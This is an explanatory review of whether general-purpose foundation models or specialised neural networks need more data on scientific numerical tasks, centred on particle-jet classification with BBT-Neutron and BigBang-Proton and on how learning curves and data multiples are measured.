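# General-purpose foundation models and specialised neural networks on scientific numerical data: accuracy and data requirements

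## What is being compared, and how extra data is measured

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to analyse numerical data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training means repeatedly running examples with known answers through the function and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to those answers. For instance, a network for molecular simulation takes the type and position of each atom and returns the molecule's energy and the force on every atom, which otherwise require a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation. Other networks identify the kind of particle that produced a spray of debris in a collider, or predict how well a compound dissolves in water.

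Most of these networks are specialised, meaning that somebody tailored their design or training to one scientific task or one type of data. The alternative is a general-purpose model or architecture (the layout of a network before any training) that nobody designed for the task. Large language models are the best-known example. A comparison of the two covers both how accurate each becomes and how many examples each needs to reach that accuracy, because examples with known answers are often scarce. *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research decisions in chemistry rest on fewer than 100 data points, which can take several years to collect.

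### Transformers, tokens and pretraining

Most generalists are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a short run of characters from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 entries. In other data, the designer chooses what a token represents. *Attention to the strengths of physical interactions* (2022) explains that Particle Transformer, a network that classifies jets (the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons leave in a detector), uses one token per particle.

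Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, a vector. The central operation is attention, which Heneka, Nieser and colleagues (2025) explain for physicists in *Large Language Models*. The network computes three vectors from each token, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A normalising function turns the scores into positive fractions that add to one, and the token's updated vector is the sum of all the values, each scaled by its fraction. The updated vector can therefore include information from any other token, however distant, although in language models it includes only information from the token itself and those before it.

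Pretraining is training on a large, general body of data before a model is applied to the task of interest. Language models are pretrained mostly by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. Heneka and colleagues put the usual quantity at 10^11 to 10^14 tokens. Chemists similarly train networks to fill in hidden parts of molecular structures.

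Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from the target task, such as a few hundred compounds with measured solubilities. In-context learning instead gives the network the labelled examples together with the query and leaves its weights unchanged. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes this process for TabPFN, a model for tabular data by Hollmann and colleagues. TabPFN takes the known materials and their measured properties as input alongside the new materials, and predicts the new materials' properties in a single pass.

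### Four kinds of generalist

"General-purpose model" can mean four quite different things, and a result for one of them says little about the rest.

The simplest comparison trains a general architecture from scratch on the same labelled data as a specialised model. BBT-Neutron, the jet classifier in *Scaling Particle Collision Data Analysis* (2024), is a task-agnostic architecture with no built-in knowledge of particle physics. If neither model has prior training, the comparison isolates the effect of the specialised design, and "more data" means more labelled jets for both.

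Heneka and colleagues adapted a half-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2.5 to take in simulated three-dimensional radio maps of the universe. They replaced the layers that turn words into vectors and back with small "connector" networks. In this setting, more data means more simulated maps for training the connectors, and sometimes the language model too, while the text the model was originally trained on stays the same. To test whether that training on text helped, the team also ran the same network with random weights.

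A language model can also receive the labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. Ostarkov and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and two other commercial models a list of 60 molecules, each written as a string of characters with its measured value, and asked for the values of 40 others. Adding data in this setup means lengthening the prompt. The amount that can be added is limited because the model's reasoning grows with the list and eventually exceeds the permitted output length.

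Finally, some models are pretrained on many numerical datasets. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, learned from many tables and predicts on a new one without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a release that handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. UNICON, from *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026), does the same for forecasting. It represents river catchments, cells of a geomagnetic grid or webpages as points in a network of relations, and adapts to each system from worked examples with its weights frozen. A user of such a model adds data by supplying more rows or worked examples, while its developer can add a different kind of data by enlarging the pretraining collection.

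Developers pretrain domain foundation models on large datasets from one field, such as molecules or genomes, and then adapt them to tasks in that field. These models are more general than a network for predicting solubility but more specialised than GPT-6 Astra. Ostarkov and colleagues class them as specialised, which is reasonable because the comparison is with general-purpose models.

### Labelled data and pretraining data

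Counting only labelled examples understates how much data a pretrained model needs, because it leaves out the data used in pretraining. GPT-6 Astra worked from 60 molecules, but it had already been trained on what Ostarkov and colleagues describe as "virtually all publicly available data". TabPFN can make predictions from a small table immediately because its developers had already trained it on synthetic tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts their number at about 130 million.

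Whether to count the pretraining data depends on the question. A chemist with 60 measurements can ignore it because someone else has already done the pretraining, but a study of whether a general design learns more efficiently than a tailored one must count it. The pretraining text may also contain the very measurements that the model later has to predict. Ostarkov and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels in the prompt. Good predictions from shuffled labels must come from somewhere other than the examples, though the source could just as easily be general chemical knowledge as a memorised answer.

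The supply of the two kinds also differs widely between fields. Heneka and colleagues note that the largest open datasets for pretraining in particle physics hold around 100 million jets, while astronomers preparing for the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, typically have only tens of thousands of simulated maps. Text is more plentiful by many orders of magnitude, so it is tempting to reuse weights from models trained on it.

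The measured size of a dataset also depends on the unit. A chemist would count each molecule as one example, so the training set in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) has 34 million examples, but it has about 920 million tokens if each atom counts as one. Training on the same molecule a hundred times adds computation but no new data.

### Why built-in structure saves data

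An inductive bias is an assumption in a model's design that favours some solutions before training. For example, a model can be designed to ignore the order in which the particles of a jet are listed. A jet is a set of particles, so their order in a data file has no meaning. A jet of n particles can be listed in n! ways (the product of all whole numbers up to n), which is 6 for three particles, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 3 × 10^64 for fifty. A model with permutation invariance returns the same output for all of these lists, while a model without it has to learn from examples that they describe the same jet. Sorting the particles by momentum beforehand makes this much easier, but a small change in momentum can then swap two entries.

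Equivariance is the related property for outputs that should change with the input. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, write it as f(g·x) = g·f(x), which means that transforming the input x by g and then applying the network f gives the same result as applying f first and then transforming its output. When a molecule rotates, its energy is invariant because it stays the same, and the forces on its atoms are equivariant because they rotate with the molecule. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the benefit is that an equivariant network starts learning with a smaller set of candidate functions, containing only those that respect the symmetry.

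*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) proved that building a symmetry into a kernel method can reduce the data needed by a factor of up to the number of transformations in the symmetry group. Kernel methods are easier to analyse than neural networks. For permutations of n particles, the factor would be n!, but this is a limit at very large sample sizes, and the approach to it can be slow. For jets, n! can be about 10^64, and no practical application will ever achieve a reduction that large.

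*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) directly measures, on a toy problem, how much training data a built-in symmetry saves a neural network. Adly scattered points over a ring, labelled them by a petal pattern that repeats n times around the centre, and recorded the smallest training set with which small networks reached 80% accuracy. In theory, each doubling of n should double the advantage of a network with the right rotational symmetry over a plain one, which corresponds to a slope of 1. The measured slope was 1.28, with a conservative uncertainty range from −0.63 to 1.72, so the experiment does not establish even whether the slope is positive. It showed much more clearly that a network with a symmetry of the wrong angle did worse than one with no symmetry at all.

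Data augmentation can achieve the same effect without changing the network's design. It means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of each example, such as rotated ones. Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation made a plain transformer as data-efficient as an equivariant one at predicting how rigid objects collide, provided it was trained for thousands of passes over the data. Augmentation therefore requires extra computation instead of extra labelled data.

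"General-purpose" is a matter of degree, because even a transformer has some structure of its own. Attention alone does not depend on the order of the tokens it sums over. Designers of language models add information about position because word order matters, whereas particles have no inherent order. Brehmer and colleagues left that information out, so both of their networks had permutation symmetry from the start.

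### The learning curve and the data multiple

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples, D. In many cases a simple formula describes it:

error = E + B · D^(−β)

E is the error that remains however many examples are added. B scales the error above this floor, and the scaling exponent β sets how fast that error falls as the number of examples grows. Halving the error above the floor takes four times the data when β = 0.5 and sixteen times the data when β = 0.25.

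The error floor has more than one source. Measurement noise contributes to it for every model. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fit a fuller formula with an extra term that shrinks as the number of weights grows. For a network of fixed size, that term adds to the floor, so a network that is too small stops improving at a higher error than a large one on the same data.

Now let the subscript G stand for the generalist and S for the specialised network. The data multiple is D_G/D_S, the number of task examples the generalist needs divided by the number the specialised network needs for the same accuracy. Below 1, the generalist needs fewer. If both have the same floor, equal error means

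B_G · D_G^(−β_G) = B_S · D_S^(−β_S)

and solving for D_G gives

D_G = (B_G/B_S)^(1/β_G) · D_S^(β_S/β_G).

When the exponents are equal, D_S appears to the first power and the multiple is a constant, (B_G/B_S)^(1/β). For a given gap in accuracy, the multiple is larger when the curve is flatter (smaller β). If the generalist's error above the floor is twice the specialist's at the same amount of data, the generalist needs 4 times the data to match it at β = 0.5, but 16 times at β = 0.25.

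When the exponents differ, the multiple depends on the amount of data. In an invented example, B is the same for both models, β_S = 0.5 and β_G = 0.4. Then D_G = D_S^1.25, and the multiple is D_S^0.25. The generalist needs 100,000 examples to match a specialised network trained on 10,000, a multiple of 10, and about 32 million to match one trained on 1,000,000, a multiple of about 32. The more accurate model can also change as data grows. If the exponents stayed the same but pretraining halved the generalist's B, again an invented figure, the generalist would be more accurate below 1,024 examples and less accurate above that. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore correctly report opposite winners if one stopped at 500 examples and the other at 50,000.

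If the floors differ, there may be no multiple to report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the generalist's floor is 0.05 and the specialised network has a floor of 0.04, B = 1 and β = 0.5. The specialised network reaches 0.05 at 10,000 examples. The multiple grows without limit as the specialised network approaches that point, and beyond it no amount of data will let the generalist match the specialised network.

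Building symmetry into a model can change either B or β. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) shows both effects for kernel methods. A finite symmetry, such as permutation, multiplies the effective number of examples, which lowers B without changing β. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation, also reduces the number of dimensions in which the model has to learn, which raises β. For force fields, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh dispute the traditional expectation that changing a neural network's architecture affects only B. Their fitted values of β ranged from 0.31 to 0.75 depending on the architecture.

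The formula summarises measurements, and sometimes does so poorly. Brehmer and colleagues found no formula that convincingly described how error fell with the size of their dataset. A more common problem is too few measurements. As Adly complains, many studies compare two models at a single sample size. This gives the difference in error at that size (the vertical gap between the two curves), but not the data multiple, which is how many times more data one model needs to reach the same error as the other (the horizontal gap).

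Sometimes a few measured scores are enough to give a range for the data multiple. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.85 (1 is perfect) at predicting a molecular orbital energy from 60 labelled molecules. The best chemical foundation model scored 0.72 with 100 molecules and 0.91 with 1,000, so it must have passed 0.85 somewhere in between. The data multiple therefore lies between 0.06 (60/1,000) and 0.6 (60/100). Ostarkov and colleagues summarise the result as 60 molecules against 1,000, which corresponds to 0.06, the end of the range more favourable to the language model.

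### How many examples pretraining is worth

The idea of measuring the benefit of pretraining in units of task data comes from an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021). They trained transformers to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python an identical network trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well, and called that amount the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was roughly 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

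The figure followed a regular pattern as long as Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of fine-tuning data, N the number of weights and k a constant. Because the exponent on D_F is small, ten times more Python raises D_T by only about half, and the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of between six and seven. Pretraining therefore helps most when fine-tuning data is scarce. When data was abundant, small pretrained models ended up worse than identical models trained from scratch, and far more Python did not fix this. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, the idea being that pretraining had made the weights hard to change, and acknowledged that better tuning might have prevented it.

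Effective data transferred compares a pretrained network with the same network untrained, while the data multiple compares the pretrained network with a specialised one. To use invented figures, suppose a general architecture needs 10 times as many examples as a specialised network when both start from scratch. If pretraining makes each of its examples count for 1,000, the general network then needs one hundredth of the specialised network's data. If pretraining makes each example count for only 2, it still needs five times as much. A network can therefore benefit greatly from pretraining and still need more data than a specialised one.

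It is uncertain how far the measured values carry over to scientific data. Hernandez and colleagues tested only transformers and one target, Python, with settings tuned for English rather than code. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) modelled the error directly as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, but it also covered only language. Similarity between the pretraining and target data mattered. In the Python experiments, mixing other programming languages into the pretraining text raised the effective data about tenfold for a model with no Python to fine-tune on. English and Python share an alphabet and many words, so they are more alike than English and a list of particle momenta.

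## Identifying particle jets with a byte-level language model

Jets are well suited to comparing a general design with specialised ones because physicists can simulate as many labelled jets as they need and train every network on the same ones. *Scaling Particle Collision Data Analysis* compares BBT-Neutron, a task-agnostic architecture, with two specialised networks, ParticleNet and Particle Transformer. BBT-Neutron is built like a language model but was trained from scratch on simulated jets, with no earlier training on text.

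### The eleven-way task

Quarks and gluons carry colour, the charge of the strong nuclear force, and a coloured particle cannot travel on its own. When a collision produces one, it turns almost at once into a jet, a spray of ordinary particles that fly in roughly the same direction. Detectors record the jet, and physicists have to infer which particle started it. They need to do this often, because nearly 70% of Higgs, W and Z bosons decay into two jets.

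*Jet-Origin Identification and Its Application at an Electron-Positron Higgs Factory* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defined the task that BBT-Neutron's developers later used. It has eleven classes: the bottom, charm, strange, up and down quarks, their antiquarks, and the gluon. The remaining quark, the top, decays too quickly to form a jet. To obtain labelled examples, Liang and colleagues simulated electron-positron collisions in the detector planned for the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), a proposed Chinese machine. Each collision produces a Higgs boson that decays into two jets. They generated a million collisions for each type of decay and used 600,000 for training, 200,000 for choosing the best version of the network and 200,000 for the final test.

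Some jets carry clear signs of the type of quark that produced them. Particles containing a b or c quark travel a short distance before they decay, so some of the tracks in the jet point back to a spot slightly away from the collision. Strange quarks tend to produce kaons. When Liang and colleagues added the species of each charged hadron (pion, kaon or proton) to the input, the share of strange jets that their network recognised rose from 47% to 67%. Up and down jets have no such marker and look much alike.

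Two measures recur in this work. Flavour tagging efficiency is the share of jets from one quark type that the network assigns to that type, whether as quark or antiquark. The charge flip rate is the share of these correctly assigned jets for which the network confused the quark with the antiquark. A network that picks one of the eleven classes at random has an efficiency of 18% for each quark type (two classes out of eleven) and a flip rate of 50%.

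*Flavor Physics at the CEPC* (2024) lists both measures for ParticleNet, from which the overall accuracy can be calculated. The network assigns 92% of b jets to the right flavour but gets the charge wrong for 18% of those, so it puts 75% (0.92 × 0.82) in the right class. The same calculation gives 73% for c, 57% for s, 31% for u and 33% for d. With 66% for gluons, the average over the eleven classes is about 55%, compared with 9% for random guessing, so a score in the fifties is good on this task.

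### From particles to bytes

BBT-Neutron receives each jet as a string of characters. The simulation provides 19 attributes for every particle, including its angles relative to the jet's axis, its energy and momentum, how far its track passes from the collision point, its electric charge, and a yes-or-no entry for each of seven particle types. The string lists the particles one after another, each as an index number, a colon, and the values in a fixed order.

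The string then becomes a sequence of bytes. A byte is a group of eight bits, which can represent any whole number from 0 to 255, and computers store ordinary text with one byte per digit or unaccented letter. In the standard code, the character "1" is 49, "2" is 50 and so on, so the number 12345 becomes

49 50 51 52 53.

BBT-Neutron can also take a number in the form in which a computer stores integers. Since 12345 = 48 × 256 + 57, this needs only two bytes:

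48 57.

In the text form, the first byte of 12543 stands for ten thousand only because four more digits follow it, so the network has to learn place value. The integer form is shorter, but the network has to learn that neighbouring numbers can have very different bytes. For example, 12543 is 48 255, and 12544 is 49 0. The index numbers and colons suggest that the jet data were given to the network as text.

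Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together. According to *Scaling Particle Collision Data Analysis*, this can split 12345 into 12, 34 and 5 in one context and into 1, 23 and 45 in another. The token IDs are also arbitrary, such as 4779 for "7" and 5014 for "8", whereas the byte codes for these digits are 55 and 56. The paper describes this encoding as a main reason why language models handle numerical data badly.

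The argument about inconsistent splitting is stronger than the one about token numbers. An ordinary language model uses a token's number only to look up a vector in a table, so it makes no difference whether two token numbers are close. BBT-Neutron seems to feed the byte values directly into its first layer, in which case 55 and 56 start out close together. The developers did not train the same transformer with byte-pair encoding for comparison, so the experiments show how well the whole design works but not how much the bytes contribute.

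The next step cuts the byte sequence into patches of fixed length, 16 bytes in the paper's example, regardless of where numbers begin or end. Two small layers then turn each patch into a vector. Because a minus sign adds a byte, the same attribute can fall in different places in different jets. The sequences are also long. If 11 of a particle's values take nine bytes each, including the comma, and the other eight take two each, the particle needs roughly 115 bytes. A jet of 22 particles then takes about 2,500 bytes, or 160 patches, while Particle Transformer represents it with 22 tokens.

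A transformer with about 160 million weights processes the patches from left to right, as language models do. It uses rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between two patches depend on how far apart they are. The model normally predicts the next patch of bytes, but for jets its output layer produces eleven scores, one for each class, and it was trained to assign a high probability to the correct class. Training made 30 passes over the data, using 512 jets for each update of the weights.

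### What the two specialised networks have built in

ParticleNet treats a jet as a graph in which each particle is connected to its nearest neighbours. A small network combines the attributes of the two particles on every connection, and ParticleNet uses the results to update each particle's description. After three rounds, it averages over all the particles and classifies the jet from the average. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the network is permutation-invariant.

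Particle Transformer keeps the attention mechanism of a language model but leaves out position encoding, so the order of the particles does not matter here either. It also adds a term for each pair of particles to the attention scores:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + U)

Q and K contain the queries and keys of all the particles, d is the length of each key, and softmax is attention's usual normalising function. The entry of U for particles i and j comes from four physical quantities: the angle between the two particles, how the momentum divides between them, their momentum relative to each other, and their combined mass. *Jet flavor tagging with Particle Transformer for Higgs factories* (Suehara, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) lists these quantities for its version of the network.

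The combined mass shows how much work such a term can save. For two particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momentum vectors p₁ and p₂,

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|².

If two particles came from the decay of a single parent, their invariant mass m is the parent's mass, whatever directions they took. Particle Transformer receives m as an input for every pair of particles, whereas BBT-Neutron would have to learn the formula for it, or something that serves the same purpose, from digits spread over a dozen or more patches.

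The specialised networks are well-tested baselines, as several groups have used them on the eleven classes. *Deep-learning jet flavor tagging for precision hadronic Higgs measurements* (2025) found broadly similar results for ParticleNet, Particle Transformer and a third specialised network, also a transformer. The two transformers did modestly better on heavy and strange quarks. Suehara and colleagues trained Particle Transformer for a different detector and also found that it could distinguish b, c and s quarks from their antiquarks. For some pairs of light quarks, such as u and anti-d, it did no better than chance.

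### Learning curves from 100 to 10 million events

The training sets for all three networks ranged from 100 to 10 million events. The specialised networks gave useful flavour tags even with small training sets and improved smoothly until they levelled off. BBT-Neutron began near chance, improved steeply and then approached their performance. For b, c and s quarks, it needed roughly ten times as many events to reach the same efficiency. This figure is approximate, with no fitted curve or uncertainty range.

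BBT-Neutron needed more data to learn charge. With fewer than 10,000 events, it chose between quark and antiquark at random. Its flip rate then fell sharply until about 30,000 events. Beyond that, it improved more steadily, much as the specialised networks did over the whole range. At around 3 million events, all three models had comparable flip rates.

BBT-Neutron and the specialised networks scored equally at 3 million events, but the data multiple could still be above 1 because the specialised networks' curves were flattening. A specialised network might have reached the same flip rate with 300,000 events and gained little afterwards, in which case BBT-Neutron would still have needed ten times as much data. With 3 million simulated jets, a user would lose little accuracy by choosing the general design.

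The developers also report that BBT-Neutron tended to overtake the specialised networks on b, s and u quarks as data increased further. Efficiency for a single flavour is weak evidence for this, because a network can raise it by assigning that label more often. A network that labelled every jet a b jet would have a b efficiency of 100%. Higher efficiency on u may therefore come with lower efficiency on d, and only a measure that includes all the classes can rule this out.

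The 2024 paper also does not state whether "10,000 events" means 10,000 jets of each class or 10,000 in total, which would be only about 900 per class. *BigBang-Proton Technical Report* (2025), on a later model from the same company, SuperSymmetry Technologies, supports the per-class reading. It replots BBT-Neutron's curves with the axis labelled as jets per class, and it describes a collection of 10 million jets of each type, which matches the largest size in the 2024 paper.

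Even if the 2024 counts are per class, the later document puts the sharp drop in BBT-Neutron's charge flips at about 100,000 jets per class instead of 10,000. Part of the gap may come from how the threshold is defined, since the earlier figure marks the point where the network starts to do better than chance, and the later one the point where it comes close to the specialised networks. If the 2024 counts were totals, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 110, which is harder to explain by a difference in definition.

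BigBang-Proton also reads bytes, but it names the class in words instead of scoring eleven options. It has its own drop at about 1,000,000 jets per class. Its developers see a trend of more general designs needing more data, and the order of the thresholds fits that view. However, BigBang-Proton also differs from BBT-Neutron in size, internal design and training history, so the form of its answer may not be why it needs more data.

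### How large the remaining gap is

*Scaling Particle Collision Data Analysis* describes BBT-Neutron's performance as comparable to the specialised networks', but gives no overall accuracy. *BigBang-Proton Technical Report* gives overall accuracy for networks that had a million jets per class, 60% of which were used for training. It also includes tests of general language models.

| Model | Labelled jets | Accuracy on 11 classes |
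|---|---|---|
| Particle Transformer | 11 million | 56.69% |
| ParticleNet | 11 million | 55.29% |
| BBT-Neutron | 11 million | 52.18% |
| BigBang-Proton | 11 million | 51.29% |
| GPT-5 | none | 16.4% |
| Grok 4 | none | 11.8% |
| Random guessing | none | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 5.45% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 1.1 million | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 1.1 million | 0% |

The figure for ParticleNet agrees with the 55% calculated above from its published efficiencies. BBT-Neutron is 3.1 percentage points behind ParticleNet and 4.5 behind Particle Transformer, and makes about 10% more errors than Particle Transformer. These gaps are too large to result from the choice of test jets. Even with only 10,000 test jets, as in the developers' evaluation of BigBang-Proton, chance would move each accuracy by about half a point. The 0.9-point difference between BBT-Neutron and BigBang-Proton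 could easily be noise.

The 2024 paper claims comparable efficiencies and flip rates at 10 million events. Whether the 4.5-point gap contradicts that claim again depends on how the events were counted. If the paper means 10 million per class, BBT-Neutron could be 4.5 points behind at one million per class and still catch up by 10 million. If it means 10 million in total, the two documents describe almost the same amount of data, and "comparable" would have to include a deficit of 4.5 points.

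Specialised networks can also improve with more training data, which makes them harder to catch up with. Suehara and colleagues found that Particle Transformer's b and c tagging was still improving considerably between 1 million and 10 million training jets. They measured how many jets of the wrong kind the network accepts when it accepts a fixed share of the right kind. Experiments often need this measure because the jets they want may be rare.

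Networks with similar overall accuracy can still differ greatly in this way. ParticleNet and Particle Transformer are only 1.4 points apart in the table. Yet *ECFA Higgs, electroweak, and top Factory Study* (2025), a European assessment of future colliders, reports that when each network accepted 80% of c jets, Particle Transformer mistook 0.2% of up and down jets for c jets, against 1% for ParticleNet. That study used a different detector and set of classes, so its figures do not carry over exactly. BBT-Neutron's developers evaluated it only by its most likely class for each jet, so how well it rejects unwanted jets under strict selection is still unknown. In a search for rare decays, this may matter more than overall accuracy.

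SuperSymmetry Technologies produced both sets of BBT-Neutron results with physicists from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing and Peking University. Some of these physicists had helped to create the eleven-class task, so the team running the specialised baselines had experience with it. If an independent group reran the experiments using the published code, that would still strengthen the evidence considerably, especially for the learning curves.

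### Whether the sudden improvement is "emergence"

The developers compare BBT-Neutron's jump to the emergent abilities of large language models, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly once a model or its training data passes a certain size. They suggest that the network begins to capture complex features once it has a critical amount of data, and that the structure built into specialised networks may prevent similar jumps. The published curves cannot rule out more ordinary explanations.

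One possibility is that the network had too little training at the small sizes. The paper gives a single recipe: 30 passes over the data with 512 jets per update. If the developers used it for every dataset, the number of updates was

updates = 30 × number of training jets / 512,

and a smaller dataset meant less training as well as fewer examples.

| Size given in the paper | Updates if it is the total | Updates if it is per class |
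|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 60 | about 640 |
| 10,000 | about 600 | about 6,400 |
| 100,000 | about 5,900 | about 64,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 59,000 | about 640,000 |

Six hundred updates is very few for a transformer with 160 million weights that starts from random values. The recipe also shrinks the updates towards the end of training, so the short runs slowed down before they had learned much. The threshold at 10,000 events may therefore partly reflect the amount of computation. With 6,400 updates, this explanation is weaker but still possible. The large network might instead have begun to memorise the 110,000 jets after going over them 30 times.

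Liang and colleagues also trained ParticleNet for 30 passes, and it did learn something from small datasets, so too few updates cannot be the whole explanation. But built-in structure can speed up training as well as reduce the data needed, and comparing models after equal numbers of passes does not separate the two effects. A better experiment would train BBT-Neutron on 10,000 jets until its error on separate validation jets stopped falling. If the jump then appeared at a smaller dataset size, the training schedule partly caused the original threshold.

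The choice of measure may also exaggerate the jump, because the flip rate depends only on which class receives the higher score. Suppose a poorly trained network has learned a little about charge and gives "b" an average probability of 0.53 for b jets and 0.51 for anti-b jets. If every jet comes out above 0.5, the network labels them all b, gets only the b jets right, and has a flip rate of exactly 50%. A little more training that removed the general preference for b would make the flip rate drop quickly, even though the network had become only slightly better at telling the two kinds of jet apart.

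This effect requires such a preference, because without one even a weak ability to recognise charge would lower the flip rate at once. The developers could check this by plotting the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises and which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss changes gradually as probabilities shift, even when the top choice stays the same. The published learning curves show only efficiencies and flip rates.

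The scale of the axis also affects how sudden the jump looks. The steep part of the charge curve lies between 10,000 and 30,000 events, which is a threefold increase in data but only half a step on an axis where each step is a factor of ten. The paper describes no repeated runs with different starting weights, which would show how much the position of the steep part varies by chance.

The developers attribute the late start to BBT-Neutron having to learn from examples what is built into the specialised networks, in particular that the order of the particles is irrelevant. They conclude that it can learn spatial symmetries from the data. This conclusion depends on how the particles are ordered, which the paper does not state. The particles in one jet discussed in the later report appear to be listed roughly from the highest energy to the lowest. If all the jets follow a rule like this, each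 jet's particles always appear in the same order, and the network can become accurate without learning that another order would describe the same jet.

Testing a trained BBT-Neutron on jets with their particles in random order would show whether it has learned the symmetry, in which case its answers would stay the same, or relies on the particles being sorted, in which case its accuracy would collapse. Reshuffling the particles on every training pass would also be useful, as a form of data augmentation that needs no new simulations. In a different task, Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation made up for a lack of built-in symmetry, given enough training passes. The same method might reduce the multiple of 10 for jets.

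There is also little reason to see the specialised networks' smooth curves as a drawback. A network that gives useful answers after training on 100 events starts well above chance, so its accuracy has less room to rise suddenly. The choice between designs depends on their accuracy at the available number of jets, so a steep climb from a much lower starting point is no advantage in itself.

### Tests of off-the-shelf language models

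*BigBang-Proton Technical Report* also concludes from two tests of existing language models that such models are fundamentally unsuited to this kind of data, but the tests are much weaker evidence than that conclusion needs.

In the first test, eight commercial and open models classified 110 jets without any training on jets or labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-5 did best, with 18 correct answers (16.4%), where random guessing would average 10. Random guessing would get 18 or more right about once in a hundred attempts, and the chance of at least one such score among eight guessing models is around 8%. GPT-5 may therefore have a slight ability to classify jets, but 110 jets are too few to be confident, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4's six correct answers are within the normal range for guessing.

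The transcripts show that Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 received the jets as a spreadsheet and sorted them by simple rules they made up. Grok 4 counted tracks that missed the collision point, treated kaons as a sign of strange quarks and used "gluon" when nothing stood out. It labelled six of the first ten jets strange and four gluon. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 considered only whether the jet came from a quark or a gluon and did not address the eleven classes.

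These results measure how well a model can devise a jet classifier from textbook knowledge. Physicists instead train networks on many examples, because the differences between jets are statistical. The comparison with BigBang-Proton is unequal, since that model had trained on 11 million labelled jets. Ostarkov and colleagues gave language models 60 labelled molecules in the prompt, and the equivalent here would be a few dozen labelled jets. At about 2,500 characters per jet, 60 jets would take up 150,000 characters, which is long but feasible for current models.

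For the second test, the developers fine-tuned two open language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1.1 million jets. Their accuracies were 0.09% and 0%. The developers take this as evidence that byte-pair encoding prevents a model from learning from large amounts of numerical data. But a model that had learned nothing and always answered "gluon" would score 9% on a balanced test. A score of 0.09% also implies a test set of at least about 1,100 jets, of which random guessing would get around 100 right, so bad luck cannot explain the low scores.

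The more likely cause is a fault in the procedure. The models may have produced text that did not match any of the eleven labels, or a mistake in the fine-tuning or scoring may have spoiled otherwise valid answers. Counting how many answers were valid labels would help to identify the fault. Replacing the text output with eleven class scores, as the developers did for BBT-Neutron, would remove the format problem and test whether a tokeniser designed for words is the obstacle. Until someone does this, the two near-zero scores do not show how well text-trained weights transfer to jets.

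Representing jets as images avoids the need to pass numerical data through a text tokeniser. *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether a pretrained model that accepts both images and text can handle several jet tasks from written instructions. The motivation is the convenience of a common interface, and the paper does not assume that training on ordinary images has taught the model anything about colliders.

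## Crystals, lake water and genomes in one next-token model

BBT-Neutron needed a special output layer to classify jets. BigBang-Proton, which SuperSymmetry Technologies released in September 2025, has no task-specific layers. It treats every task as the continuation of a text, whether the answer is a type of jet, the energy of a crystal or the next letter of a genome. One network with 1.5 billion weights can therefore learn from several sciences at once. Its developers pretrained it from scratch on ordinary text and numerical datasets together, then fine-tuned it on each task. *BigBang-Proton Technical Report* argues that it matches or exceeds specialised models in most of these sciences.

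### How numbers become text

In the raw data, a crystal such as Ag₂SnYb (silver, tin and ytterbium) is a set of numbers giving the shape of its repeating unit, called the unit cell, and the position of each atom inside it. The developers turn these numbers into sentences that state the formula, the number of atoms of each element, the cell's lengths, angles and volume, and the coordinates of every atom. The prompt then contains a question about the energy, and the network writes its answer one character at a time.

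This is an awkward way to learn a quantity, because training rewards the network for each correct character rather than for being close. If the true value is −1.99, the answer −2.00 has three wrong digits but is off by only 0.01, while −1.09 has one wrong digit and is off by 0.90. A network that outputs a single number can be trained to reduce the distance from the true value directly.

Like BBT-Neutron, BigBang-Proton reads bytes, so it always splits a number into single digits. However, it looks up a separate learned vector for each byte value, as an ordinary language model does for its tokens, so the neighbouring byte codes of 7 and 8 don't help it learn that the two digits are close in value.

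The developers also replaced standard attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, with what they call Monte Carlo attention. It divides the text into groups of 16 to 32 bytes and computes attention only within each group. At every layer, the groups first exchange some of their bytes, so information spreads through the whole text. With groups of 32, a byte can receive information from 992 others after one layer and 32,736 after two. The report extrapolates this to 10^30 bytes for the full 20 layers, but the developers pretrained on sequences of 65,536 bytes.

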